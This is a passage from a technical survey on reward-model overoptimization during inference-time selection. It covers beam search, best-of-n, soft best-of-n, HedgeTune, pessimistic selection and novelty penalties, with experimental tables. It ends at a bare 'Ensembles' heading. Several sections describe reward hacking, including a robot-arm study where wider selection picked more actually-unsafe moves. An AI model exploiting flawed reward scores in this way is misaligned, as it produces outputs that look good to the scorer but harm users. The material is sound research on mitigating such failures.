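For math problems, developers often score each reasoning step with a process reward model. A step-level beam search generates several possible next steps, keeps the highest-scoring partial solutions, and repeats the process from those. Its settings are the beam width, which is the number of partial solutions it keeps, and the number of continuations it generates. The gold reward is whether the final answer is correct, so researchers can measure quality without a second reward model.

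Joo and Klabjan (2026) explain in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* that errors compound in this kind of search. If the search keeps only one partial solution, a single wrong choice can make the correct answer unreachable. With a 5% chance of such a mistake at each step, only 36% of 20-step solutions stay on a correct path. A wider beam tolerates more scoring errors but does not remove the problem.

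In their experiments, a step-level search with a budget of 16 solved 72.4% of a set of competition problems with a small Qwen math model, while best-of-16 with the same reward model solved 75.2%. With a budget of 64, the two methods solved 76.6% and 76.8%. The larger budget helped the step-level search in all eight combinations of model and benchmark, so these results show inefficiency, not overoptimization. A variant that keeps high-scoring partial solutions only if they differ enough from one another did better, because similar solutions tend to share scoring errors. With a second model, Phi-3.5-mini, it raised accuracy at a budget of 64 from 66.4% to 70.2%.

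*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective* (2024) sorted math problems by difficulty and found that on the easier ones, beam search lost accuracy as the compute budget grew, but best-of-n did not. On harder problems, beam search consistently did better than best-of-n. The researchers suggest that the scorer is mostly right about easy problems, so further search mainly amplifies the spurious features it rewards, while on hard problems the model needs help to find a correct answer.

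*Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) found that the decline also depends on whether the problems resemble the scorer's training data. Beam search remained competitive on MATH, but on two benchmarks unlike that data, it got worse as the search budget grew. For one version of the search, the decline began at a beam width of about five on OlympiadBench and three on SciQA, far below the values of n at which best-of-n usually peaks.

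*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) compared two scorers, a process reward model and the language model's own confidence in its text, using the same search on 5,975 questions from ten subjects. The table shows the change in accuracy from a beam width of 1, which involves no selection, to a width of 4.

| Language model | Scored by its own confidence (points) | Scored by a process reward model (points) |
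|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | About 0 | +3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −5.4 | +6.2 |
| Mistral-7B | −3.9 | +8.9 |

The drop for Llama may be partly due to chance, since its standard error at width 4 was 3.4 points. Widths above 4 took too much computation to test, so the experiment doesn't show at what width the process reward model would stop helping.

Dalal and colleagues explain the losses with a formula for the largest useful number of candidates:

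1 + exp(Δ² / (2σ²))

Here Δ is the difference in quality between correct and incorrect candidates, and σ is the standard deviation of the scorer's random error. The formula assumes that exactly one candidate is correct, whatever the size of the pool. If the share of correct candidates instead stayed the same as the pool grew, random error alone would never make a larger pool harmful. The measured losses therefore more likely come from errors that are worst among the top-scoring steps, such as high confidence in fluent but wrong reasoning.

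*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) constructs a case in which beam search does much worse than sampling from the tilted distribution, even though the scorer makes no errors. Halfway through, the search discards every partial solution that begins with a certain token, unless the beam is exponentially wide.

Wider beams can also reduce quality when decoding uses no reward model. *From r to Q* (2024) used ordinary beam search, which looks for the most probable text, on a 6-billion-parameter model trained with PPO to summarize. With two beams, the summaries were shorter and GPT-4 preferred them more often. With five or seven, the win rate fell and the summaries became much longer. Models trained with DPO behaved similarly. One explanation is that PPO had raised the probability of answers its reward model favors, so searching for probable text continued the optimization. But searching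 for confident text also hurt the Llama and Mistral models in the experiment by Dalal and colleagues, so the decline may not require a learned reward.

### Temperature and top-p

Temperature and top-p determine which candidates best-of-n can choose from, although neither setting uses a reward. At a very low temperature, sixteen samples may be nearly identical, so ranking them with the reward model makes little difference. A higher temperature makes the candidates more varied but usually lowers their average quality.

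If the candidates' proxy rewards are normal with mean μ and standard deviation s, best-of-16 has an average proxy reward of μ + 1.77s. Suppose raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 lowers both the average proxy reward and the average gold reward from 0 to −0.2, and raises s from 0.8 to 1.0. A single answer gets worse on average, but the proxy reward of best-of-16 rises from 1.41 to 1.57. At n = 4, the two temperatures give about the same proxy reward. The best temperature therefore depends on n, and a developer should tune temperature and n together.

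The gold reward depends on where the extra spread comes from. Suppose the standard deviation of true quality is 0.6 at both temperatures, and only the scoring errors become more variable. By the formula for random noise, the gold reward of best-of-16 then falls from 0.80 to 0.44 while the proxy reward rises. In this invented example, choosing the temperature by proxy reward would overoptimize, even though temperature itself does not involve the reward model.

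Top-p has a different effect because it removes unlikely tokens completely. If an answer contains even one excluded token, best-of-n cannot find it, however large n is. This could exclude rare, strange answers that the reward model overrates, but also rare correct ones. The truncated model can also diverge far from the original in KL terms. With top-p at 0.95, each remaining token becomes at most 1/0.95 times as likely, which over 200 tokens allows a KL divergence of up to 10.3 nats. Best-of-n would need an n of about 78,000 to reach that. None of this divergence comes from optimizing a reward, which is another reason not to judge overoptimization by KL divergence alone.

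Few measurements exist. Joo and Klabjan found that their more diverse search beat ordinary beam search by 8.0 points at a temperature of 0.3, 4.6 points at 0.7 and 4.0 points at 1.0. They suggest that encouraging variety helps more at low temperatures because the candidates are more redundant. The test used only 100 problems, so differences of a few points could be noise.

A developer who returns a single sample and uses the reward model only to choose a temperature is in a similar position to one choosing a merge coefficient. Any bias in the reward model towards cautious or conventional wording would shift the chosen temperature, no matter how many prompts the developer used.

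### Tuning temperature and reward strength together

Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, combine a temperature with exponential tilting. Their target distribution gives answer y a probability proportional to

p(y)^α · exp(β · r(y))

where p is the reference model. The exponent α acts as an inverse temperature, so values above 1 favor answers that the reference model considers likely. In this formula β is the strength of the reward, not a penalty. Setting α = 1 gives ordinary tilting, and α = 0 ignores the reference model's probabilities. A negative β favors answers with low scores, which makes sense if the proxy is wrong more often than chance.

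To approximate this distribution, they draw n answers from the reference model and choose one at random, with weights proportional to exp((α − 1) · ln p(y) + β · r(y)). This is soft best-of-n with the reference model's log-probability added to the score. An answer that is very unlikely under the reference model then needs a higher reward to get the same weight. The exponent α applies to the probability of the whole answer, so the result differs from sampling each token at a temperature of 1/α, for the same reason that DeRa differs from retraining.

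To choose α and β, a developer samples answers to each of 200 calibration prompts and records their proxy and gold rewards. Gradient ascent then adjusts α and β to maximize the average gold reward of the selected answers. The language model's weights never change, and the developer needs no gold rewards after calibration.

In the first test, the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5-7B answered multiple-choice science questions with the help of an artificial proxy whose accuracy the researchers could set. On 4,041 held-out questions, sampling from the model alone gave 63.4% accuracy, and always taking its most likely answer gave 66.1%. Following the proxy alone gave the proxy's own accuracy, so a proxy with 30% accuracy would do much worse than the model. With calibrated settings, accuracy was generally higher than with either source alone. A useless proxy lost its influence when the researchers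 required β to be positive. When they allowed negative values, a proxy with less than 40% accuracy became useful again as a guide to which answers to avoid.

The test shows that calibration can detect an unreliable proxy, but this case is easier than the usual problem. Each question had at most five possible answers, which allowed exact sampling. In contrast, a learned reward model often fails on rare answers that a small calibration sample may not include.

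The second test replaced the reward model with the log-probabilities of four small language models, averaged over tokens to avoid favoring short answers. One model generated up to 200 answers to each grade-school math problem, and all four were used to choose among them. The table gives accuracy averaged over different values of n. The calibrated column shows the accuracy from choosing the answer with the highest weighted score, and the best-of-n column shows the accuracy of whichever scoring rule did best.

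| Model that generates the answers | One sample (%) | Best-of-n (%) | Calibrated weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7 | 59.4 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1 | 63.2 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6 | 75.5 | 76.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5 | 84.5 | 84.3 |

Calibration added one to three points for the three weaker models and nothing for the strongest. Much of the overall improvement comes from having a better model judge the answers. When Gemma generated them, the calibrated weight on Phi was 33.9, and the next largest was 10.2. A single answer from Phi was also more accurate than the other three models' best results with Phi's help. Wang and colleagues report that accuracy rose more steadily with n under calibrated weights than under best-of-n, which suggests that calibration reduces the harm from a large n. Neither test used a learned reward model, so it is still unknown how well 200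 gold labels would correct one.

### Where quality has been measured

The evidence differs greatly from one setting to another.

| Setting | Quality measured across a range of values? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| λ in DeRa, with a length reward | Yes | Quality fell as the proxy reward rose |
| λ in DeRa, with learned preferences | Yes | The best λ was above, near or below 1, depending on the model |
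| w in ARGS | No, only at the chosen value | Unknown |
| Strength of controlled decoding | Yes, below 10 nats | Quality improved, mostly with blockwise selection |
| Width of a step-level search | Yes | Accuracy rose on some tasks and fell on others |
| Temperature and top-p, chosen by a learned reward model | No | Unknown |

The evidence that a learned scorer causes harm is strongest for the width of step-level searches. For temperature and top-p, the argument that overoptimization occurs still relies on calculations like the one above.

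## Choosing a safer setting and softening the selection

A developer with a flawed reward model can keep it but rely on it less. In best-of-n sampling, this means either drawing fewer answers or drawing many and choosing among them less strictly. For either approach, the developer needs to know roughly where the gold reward peaks, which requires some gold scores.

### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n draws one of n sampled answers at random, with probability proportional to exp(λ · r), where r is the proxy reward. If three answers score 0, 1 and 2, then at λ = 1 the method returns them 9%, 24% and 67% of the time. At λ = 3, it returns the top answer 95% of the time. Setting λ = 0 is the same as taking one sample from the reference model, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n.

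Softening matters most when n is large. Every extra sample adds optimization pressure in ordinary best-of-n, but in soft best-of-n with a fixed λ, extra samples bring the output distribution closer to exponential tilting with strength λ. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that the KL divergence between the two distributions shrinks in proportion to 1/n. (The paper's λ is a temperature, the reciprocal of the λ used here.) If all scores lie between 0 and 1, this divergence is at most ε nats whenever λ is at most ln(1 + 4nε). To keep it within 0.1 nats, λ can be up to 3.7 with 100 samples and up to 6.0 with 1,000.

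The divergence from the reference model also has a ceiling. For scores between 0 and R, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, prove that it is at most

ln( n / (1 + (n − 1) · exp(−λR)) )

The KL divergence between soft best-of-n and the reference model never exceeds λR, however large n is. With λR = 2, the divergence is at most 2 nats for soft best-of-1,000, compared with 5.9 for ordinary best-of-1,000.

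Aminian and colleagues also compared limits on how much gold reward each method can lose. Best-of-n has the smaller limit if the proxy is perfect, but an intermediate λ can have the smaller one if the proxy is flawed. A smaller limit doesn't ensure a better result. They tested the methods on a 1-billion-parameter language model, using prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers and another language model to judge quality. With a weak reward model, quality fell at large n, and softer selection reduced the decline.

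### Best-of-Poisson

Soft best-of-n has two numbers to tune. Khalaf and colleagues propose Best-of-Poisson, which has only one. For each prompt, the developer draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs ordinary best-of-n with that many samples. The average number of samples is μ + 1.

Best-of-Poisson closely matches exponential tilting when both use percentiles instead of raw scores. At the same average percentile, its divergence from the reference model is at most 0.007 nats higher than that of exponential tilting. For ordinary best-of-n, the largest gap is about 0.023 nats, at n = 3. Best-of-Poisson is therefore useful mostly because μ can take any value, while n must be a whole number and can't be set between 1 and 2.

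Best-of-Poisson, which Khalaf and colleagues describe as an approximation to RLHF that needs no training, closely matches the ideal RLHF solution when the raw reward scores are spread evenly over their range. This condition matters because the ideal solution reweights responses using their raw scores, while Best-of-Poisson uses only the order of those scores.

### HedgeTune

HedgeTune, from the same paper, finds the best setting for any of these three methods. It works as follows:

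1. Sample answers from the reference model and score them with the reward model.
2. Convert each score to its percentile u among the reference model's answers.
3. Get a gold score for the same answers, and pair it with the percentile.
4. For a given setting, use the pairs to estimate the marginal gain, meaning how fast the average gold reward changes as the setting increases.
5. Search for the setting where the marginal gain is zero, for example by bisection. For best-of-n, round it to the nearest whole number.

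If g(u) is the average gold reward at percentile u, the condition for best-of-n is

∫ g(u) · (1 + n · ln u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

with u running from 0 to 1. The factor 1 + n · ln u is positive for answers that become more likely as n increases and negative for those that become less likely. At the peak, the two groups balance. For the earlier worked example, g(u) = u − 0.5u⁹, the condition becomes

1/(n + 1)² = 4.5/(n + 9)²

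The solution is n = 6.13, which rounds to 6, the peak found before.

For soft best-of-n, HedgeTune computes the selection probabilities from percentiles instead of raw scores. The condition is then that the covariance between gold reward and percentile, computed within each pool of n answers and weighted by those probabilities, averages zero over pools. While this covariance is positive, the higher-ranked answers among those the method selects are still better on average, so a larger λ helps. The paper's main text states the condition using the covariance over all selected answers, which is correct only as n becomes very large. The derivation in its appendix uses the covariance within each pool.

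The marginal gain is zero at a minimum as well as at a maximum, so a developer should check that it changes from positive to negative. For best-of-n, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that the curve of gold reward against n has no more turning points than the curve of gold reward against percentile. If the percentile curve has a single peak, the developer can stop at the first n where another sample no longer helps. Soft best-of-n has no such guarantee, and Khalaf and colleagues report that simple estimates for it were numerically unstable.

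### Softer selection or fewer samples?

The worked example also allows a comparison between the methods, each at its best setting:

| Selection rule | Setting | Expected gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, with n too large | n = 100 | 0.53 |
| Best-of-n | n = 6 | 0.66 |
| Soft best-of-100 | λ ≈ 8 | 0.65 |
| Best-of-Poisson | μ ≈ 6.5 | 0.65 |

Softening the selection recovers nearly all the gold reward that best-of-100 loses, but plain best-of-6 still does slightly better. At λ = 8, softening makes the very top answers about eight times as likely as under the reference model, while best-of-6 makes them six times as likely. A rule that favors the top answers less can do better than any of these. In this example, picking at random from the top 30% of a large pool gives an expected gold reward of 0.69.

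Softening the selection and capping n also performed similarly in measurements on real reward models. Gui and colleagues tested 65 combinations of five tasks with checkable answers and 13 learned reward models, using public sets of 32 answers per prompt. On half the prompts, they compared the average correctness of the four highest-scoring answers with that of all 32. If the top four were worse than average, they used the same prompts to choose a cap on n, then tested it on the other half.

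Six of the 65 combinations failed this check, all on a code-generation task. For those six, the cap and a form of soft best-of-n each raised the share of correct answers by 9.2 percentage points over best-of-32. The cap takes less compute because the developer generates fewer answers.

### The experiments of Khalaf and colleagues

In the earlier experiment, where Khalaf and colleagues built a defect into the top 5% of answers, the softer rule that gained about 10% was soft best-of-n with a tuned λ. They plotted the chance that the selected answer beats a random one by at least 10%, not the average gold score. They also tried defects in the top 10%, 15% and 20%. The advantage of softening generally grew with n.

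Their second experiment used trained proxies, following the setup of Coste and colleagues. A 1.4-billion-parameter model wrote the answers, and a reward model trained on human preferences supplied the gold scores. They trained 44-million-parameter proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with four random seeds for each dataset. In one version, they flipped 25% of the labels. Each proxy scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts.

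In some runs, the gold reward rose and then fell, more noticeably with noisy labels and smaller datasets. In those runs, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ reached the same peak as best-of-n and then stayed nearly level as n increased. In other runs, the gold reward fell from the start, so the best choice was λ = 0, which ignores the proxy. In a few, it fell or stayed flat at first and rose only at large n, so a developer who stopped at the first decline would have missed the improvement.

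These experiments show that a good setting usually exists. They provide less evidence about whether a developer could find it in advance, because the tuned settings and the curves come from the same 800 prompts.

### The need for gold scores

The main objection to HedgeTune is that it requires gold scores, and developers use a reward model because they lack them. Khalaf and colleagues reply that calibration happens only once, so a developer can use a large language model as a judge, or a reward model too expensive for everyday use. Scoring 32 answers to each of 200 calibration prompts takes 6,400 judgments, while having the judge choose among 16 answers to each of a million prompts takes 16 million.

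The reply is convincing on cost, but it assumes that the judge does not share the proxy's errors. A moderately biased judge is good enough for choosing n, but one that misses most of the proxy's errors offers no protection. Suppose the true gold reward in the worked example is u − 0.5u⁹ and the judge's scores follow u − 0.3u⁹ because they capture only part of the penalty. HedgeTune would then choose n = 11 instead of 6, which loses only about 7% of the possible gain because the curve is flat near its peak. If the judge's scores instead followed u − 0.1u⁹, they would never decline as n grows, and calibration would recommend as many samples as the developer can generate.

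The calibration answers also have to include some from the region where the proxy fails. Gui and colleagues prove that if two gold reward curves differ only in the top share δ of answers, their best-of-n results differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ times the range of the gold reward. A fault in the top 0.1% can therefore change the best-of-32 result by at most about 3% of the range, but the best-of-1,000 result by up to about 63%. Calibrating on 32 answers per prompt doesn't show that a larger n is safe, even if the gold reward is still rising at 32.

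Some methods try to work without gold scores. *Best-of-Tails* adjusts how strictly it selects based on the shape of the proxy scores, and is more cautious when they have a heavy tail. But the shape alone isn't enough to tell whether the top answers are good. Gui and colleagues tested whether a simple measure of the spread among top scores could predict where a cap would help, and it did worse than chance. Their measure using gold labels was nearly perfect, but so was ordinary ranking accuracy, which also requires labels. They could not run *Best-of-Tails* on the same data.

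### When the prompts change

A setting calibrated on one kind of prompt may not suit another. All the top-ranked failures that Gui and colleagues found were in code generation, and the same reward models passed the check on math, science questions, general knowledge and instruction following. With the reward model Eurus-RM-7B, correctness on code peaked at n = 2 and had dropped by 5.9 points by n = 32. For three other reward models, any selection did harm, with losses of 7.6 to 17.1 points at n = 32. A developer who had calibrated on math would have kept n at 32 for programming questions too.

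The input format can matter just as much. Gui and colleagues used a reward model called Tulu to score 256 answers to each of 500 math problems. When the model was given both the question and the answer, accuracy peaked at n = 64, with no clear decline afterwards. When it was given only the answer, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and had fallen 6 points by n = 256. Replacing the question with a placeholder produced no clear decline, so the missing question does not fully explain the drop. The answer-only version also changed the chat formatting, which may have made the reward model's scores less reliable.

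The remedy is to calibrate separately for each kind of prompt, and to recalibrate whenever the mix of prompts changes or the developer updates the language model or the reward model. "One-time" calibration is therefore reasonable for a system with a single stable task, but unlikely to be enough for a chat product whose users keep finding new uses for it.

### Robot policies

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) tested these remedies on a simulated robot arm. The model turns camera images and an instruction into arm movements. At each decision it proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements, and a simulator predicted their results and scored them for safety and progress. Because the whole experiment ran in simulation, the researchers could add known errors to the predictions and rescore the chosen movements with an error-free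 simulator. They used three kinds of error: noise of about 10 cm in object positions, an arm that responds too weakly, and an arm that responds too strongly.

More candidates still helped a little on average across 60 cases and all three errors. Going from n = 1 to n = 75 raised the share of episodes in which the robot finished the task safely from 43.8% to 47.0%, or to 49.8% with error-free scores. The share of episodes with a safety violation fell from 10.3% to 9.1%, or to 4.5% with error-free scores.

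Some groups of tasks did get worse, though the researchers picked out these groups after seeing the results. For tasks near simulated human hands with an over-responsive arm, safe completion fell from 82% at n = 30 to 70% at n = 75. The predicted reward fell too, so this group does not meet the strict definition of overoptimization. In a group of obstacle-avoidance tasks with position noise, the predicted reward did rise while the error-free reward fell slightly.

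The individual decisions give the clearest sign of reward hacking. With position noise, the researchers replayed saved decisions and always chose the best-scoring movement that the simulator predicted to be safe. The number of choices that were actually unsafe rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75 candidates. A safety filter that uses the same predictions cannot catch these mistakes.

The researchers then fixed n at 75, divided the scores by their typical spread, and tried soft best-of-n with four values of λ. The table compares ordinary best-of-75 with one of the better λ values for each kind of error.

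| Error in the predictions | λ | Safe completion (%) | Episodes with a violation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 16 | 48.7 → 53.0 | 7.8 → 5.2 |
| Arm responds too strongly | 8 | 47.8 → 52.2 | 9.5 → 7.2 |
| Noisy object positions | 2 | 44.5 → 45.8 | 9.8 → 8.2 |

No single λ was best for both safe completion and violations under every kind of error. Very soft selection, at λ = 0.5, lost most of the benefit of using a score. The improvements are also uncertain. Each figure comes from 600 episodes, so a difference of about four points in safe completion is only around one and a half standard errors, and picking the better values of λ after seeing the results makes the gains look larger.

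Khattar and colleagues also tested whether calibration transfers to new tasks. They fitted the weights on safety and progress to error-free scores from three cases, then tested these weights on the remaining 57. With an over-responsive arm, safe completion rose slightly, from 52.3% to 53.9%. With an under-responsive arm, it fell from 54.2% to 48.8%, and violations rose from 3.2% to 5.1%. The calibrated version selected more strictly than the fitting procedure assumed, which may explain part of the result. Still, three cases were too few to represent the other 57.

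### Merge coefficients and extrapolation strength

HedgeTune does not work for merging or extrapolation. It can predict the effect of any n from one pool of answers, because best-of-n only reweights what the reference model already writes. A new merge coefficient changes the answers, so the developer has to sample answers from each candidate model and get gold scores for them.

A developer can get more from a small number of gold scores by first using the proxy to narrow the range of settings. By the earlier formula for luck in a search, testing 11 settings on 200 prompts each could lose up to 0.15 standard deviations of gold reward on average. Testing 5 settings on 400 prompts each lowers that limit to 0.09 and takes slightly fewer scores. The candidates should include some settings well below the proxy's peak, because a bias that grows with the setting puts that peak at too high a setting.

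The experiment by Wang and colleagues described earlier is the closest test of tuning several coefficients on gold labels. They used 200 math problems to calibrate the weights on four models' scores. On new problems, the calibrated weights gave at least four points higher accuracy than equal weights for three of the four models that wrote the answers, but did not improve accuracy for the strongest. Those weights combine scores instead of model parameters, but the search problem is similar.

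If gold scores are unavailable, a second reward model trained on different preference data can serve as a partial check, as in Zheng and colleagues' choice of extrapolation strength. The developer should stop where the second model's score begins to fall, even if the first model's is still rising.

The developer can also choose a setting below the one where the proxy score peaks. In the earlier model of extrapolation, the true improvement starts with slope g, and the reward model adds an undeserved bonus with slope b. The table shows how much of the best possible gain the developer keeps at the extrapolation strength where the proxy peaks and at 70% of that strength.

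| Bias compared with true slope (b/g) | Gain kept at the proxy's peak | Gain kept at 70% of it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 75% | Almost 100% |
| 1 | 0% | 84% |
| 1.5 | −125% | 44% |

Stopping early loses 9% of the gain if the reward model is unbiased, and avoids a much larger loss if the bias is large. The 70% figure is only an illustration. Stopping early makes things worse if the reward model undervalues stronger settings, and it requires a safe setting to move back towards. Extrapolation has one at α = 0, as does a merge with the reference model, but a merge of two specialized models does not.

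## Correcting the score: pessimism and ensembles

HedgeTune and soft best-of-n change how strictly a developer selects answers, but they leave the reward model's scores unchanged. Pessimistic methods lower an answer's score when that score may be wrong, and ensembles combine several reward models so that one model's mistake has less effect.

### Coverage and the limits of best-of-n

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, asked how close a developer can get to some better model π* by sampling from the reference model and using an imperfect reward model. Their results depend on two quantities. The first is ε, the reward model's root-mean-square error over the reference model's answers. The second is coverage:

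C = average of π*(y) / π_ref(y) over the answers y that π* gives

A low C means the reference model already gives π*'s answers fairly often. If good answers make up 4% of the reference model's output, and π* returns only those, each becomes 25 times as likely, so C is 25.

For any selection method, there are problems where its average gold reward falls short of π* by at least ¼ · √C · ε. For best-of-n, the shortfall is at most, up to a constant factor,

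R · C · ln(R/ε) / n + ε · √n

where R is the top of the reward scale. The first term shrinks as n grows, because a larger sample is more likely to include an answer as good as π*'s. The second term is the risk of overoptimization. Best-of-n makes any answer at most n times as likely, so it raises the mean squared error of the returned answers to at most nε², and their average error to at most ε√n. With an ε of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the average error is at most 0.2 for best-of-16. At n = 400 the limit reaches 1, the whole scale, and no longer offers any protection.

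The researchers also proved that the damage can be as large as the second term allows, up to logarithmic factors. This worst-case result uses specially constructed reward models, so it doesn't imply that quality declines with every reward model.

Even with the best possible n, the worst-case shortfall of best-of-n shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3), where ε is the reward model's error. Cutting that error eightfold would therefore cut the shortfall fourfold, while an ideal method's shortfall would fall eightfold. Best-of-n does better if the largest ratio π*(y)/π_ref(y) is small, not just the average. If π* gives 0.1% of its answers 10,000 times as often as the reference model and the rest about equally often, the average ratio is only about 11, but the largest is 10,000.

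### The pessimistic algorithm

Huang and colleagues' alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, aims to return each answer with probability

π_ref(y) · max(0, (r(y) − λ) / β)

where the developer chooses β, and λ is whatever cutoff makes the probabilities sum to one. It works as follows:

1. Sample n answers from the reference model and score them.
2. Find the λ for which the weights max(0, (r − λ)/β) average 1 over the sample.
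3. Go through the answers in turn, accepting each with probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight.
4. Return the first accepted answer, or an extra unselected sample if none is accepted.

Exponential tilting multiplies an answer's odds by a fixed factor for each extra point of reward, but here the weight rises only linearly. Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and β is 0.02. The cutoff λ is then 0.8, so the method never returns an answer from the bottom 80% and makes the highest-scoring answers ten times as likely. Drawing more samples does not raise this factor.

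With enough samples, the shortfall is at most, again up to a constant,

√C · ε + β · C + ε² / β

A large β makes the method too conservative, and a small one makes it vulnerable to reward model errors. At β = ε/√C, the shortfall is proportional to √C · ε, which matches the lower bound for any method. This guarantee holds however large n becomes, a property Huang and colleagues call "scaling-monotonic". It only guarantees a minimum quality, though, and they note that performance can still decline with n if it starts above that minimum.

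The algorithm was tested on questions with checkable answers, using up to 8,192 samples per question. The table shows how much accuracy rose over a single answer from the language model Phi-3-Mini, first for best-of-8,192 and then for the pessimistic method.

| Reward model | GSM8K (%) | MMLU (%) | MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6 → 0.9 | −5.6 → −0.7 | 3.3 → 3.4 |
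| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | 4.1 → 5.6 | 7.6 → 14.3 | 15.4 → 18.4 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | 12.1 → 12.0 | 25.4 → 24.5 | 41.7 → 41.5 |
| Armo-RM (7 billion) | 13.1 → 12.4 | 16.2 → 21.1 | 21.7 → 26.7 |

The pessimistic method did better in eight of the twelve cases and never did worse by more than a point, though many of the differences are not statistically significant. The comparison also favors it, because the researchers used the best β for each case but left n at 8,192. The table therefore shows that the method prevents much of the harm from a very large n, but not that it beats best-of-n with a well-chosen n.

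### Does best-of-n need replacing?

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) gives a more favorable account of best-of-n. It measures quality by win rate, the probability that the selected answer is better than a single answer from the reference model. It measures the reward model's error by ε_pw, the share of pairs of answers from the reference model that the reward model ranks wrongly, with ties counting as half an error.

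Under these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, so no other way of selecting from the same samples and scores can offer a substantially better worst-case guarantee. The two papers are consistent because a method can have a high win rate and a low average reward. Suppose nearly all reference answers have gold rewards between 0.50 and 0.52, and a selection rule returns an answer with a gold reward of 0.52 in 95% of cases and 0 in the other 5%. The rule wins about 95% of comparisons, but its average gold reward is 0.494, below the reference model's 0.51.

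Win rate is a natural measure for a chat product, since people usually judge chat answers by comparing them, but it is a poor one when rare failures do serious harm. For questions with right or wrong answers, the two measures are equivalent, and both papers find tuned best-of-n close to optimal. That may be why Huang and colleagues' method showed little advantage in their experiments when the reward model was good.

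Sriraman and Block agree that too large an n leads to reward hacking. Their upper bound on the lost win rate includes a term that grows with n · ε_pw, but the bound is too loose to help a developer choose n. If the reward model misranks 30% of pairs (ε_pw = 0.3), n · ε_pw is already 1.2 at n = 4, while the lost win rate can never exceed 1.

To make a large n safe, they propose returning a random answer from the top 1/M of the sample. With M = 10 and n = 100, the rule picks one of the ten highest-scoring answers. No answer becomes much more than M times as likely as it was without selection, so extra samples add almost no optimization pressure. They also prove that this rule is optimal for win rate if the developer chooses M well, and that the algorithm of Huang and colleagues can be arbitrarily worse by that measure.

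In the earlier worked example, picking from the top 30% gave an expected gold reward of 0.69, against 0.66 for best-of-6. If the proxy scores are evenly spread, InferenceTimePessimism reaches 0.67 with the best β, about 0.08. The three results are close, and each depends on choosing n, M or β well, which requires gold scores. The paper by Sriraman and Block is purely theoretical, so nobody has shown how the top-fraction rule compares on real reward models in their setting.

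### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

InferenceTimePessimism treats two answers with the same score alike, even if one is ordinary and the other bizarre. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) instead estimates how unreliable each score is. Its method, caution, reverses a reinforcement learning technique that gives an agent a bonus for reaching situations it cannot predict.

A reward model converts each answer into a long list of internal numbers, or features, before it produces a score. The researchers train a small second network, the predictor, to reproduce those features for typical answers from the language model. On an unusual answer, the predictor tends to make larger errors. The corrected score is

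r(y) − λ · (distance between predicted and actual features)²

and the developer returns the answer for which this is highest. Training the predictor takes only prompts and sampled answers, with no preference labels. Scoring an answer requires a pass through the predictor and access to the reward model's features, so the added cost is of the same order as running the reward model. The cost of generating answers does not change.

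The researchers used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with the OASST reward model, which had also done worst in Huang and colleagues' tests. They trained the predictor only on answers to GSM8K training questions. The table gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

| Score used for selection | GSM8K (%) | MATH-500 (%) | BIG-Bench Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
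| Reward minus penalty | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalty reduced the drop after the peak from 7.7 points to 1.5 and raised the peak by 3.3 points. The paper describes accuracy as rising steadily with n, but its own figures show this small drop. It also reports a 15.5% improvement over the reward model's final accuracy, but this compares caution at its best n with the reward model at n = 512. With both at n = 512, the improvement is 9.6 points, or about 13%.

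The last row of the table shows that choosing the most familiar answer, regardless of its reward, did nearly as well as the combined score on GSM8K and better on the other two benchmarks. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, using the reward model's score at all reduced accuracy. Most of the benefit in these tests therefore comes from preferring typical answers. Some of it may come from formatting. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model's top choice among 1,000 answers was a wordy, incorrect solution that ignored the required answer format, and the penalty moved it down to 996th place.

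A preference for typical answers can also reject good ones. Yu and colleagues put the reward and the penalty on a common scale and got the best GSM8K results with about 80% of the weight on the penalty. If the reward gets the remaining 20%, an answer whose penalty is one standard deviation higher than another's needs a reward four standard deviations higher to make up for it. A correct proof by an unusual method, or an original short story, would have little chance of being selected. People usually draw hundreds of samples to find a rare good answer, but the penalty suppresses rare answers. Grade-school math hardly tests this problem, since correct solutions to easy problems mostly look alike.

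A predictor with lower error is not necessarily better either. The larger predictors reproduced the features with about half the error of the smaller ones, but accuracy at n = 512 was 78% to 80% with the larger predictors and 81% to 82% with the smaller ones. A strong predictor also has low error on strange answers, so its error is less useful for identifying them. With predictors trained on the output of a random network instead of the reward model's features, accuracy at n = 512 never exceeded 75%.

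### Ensembles

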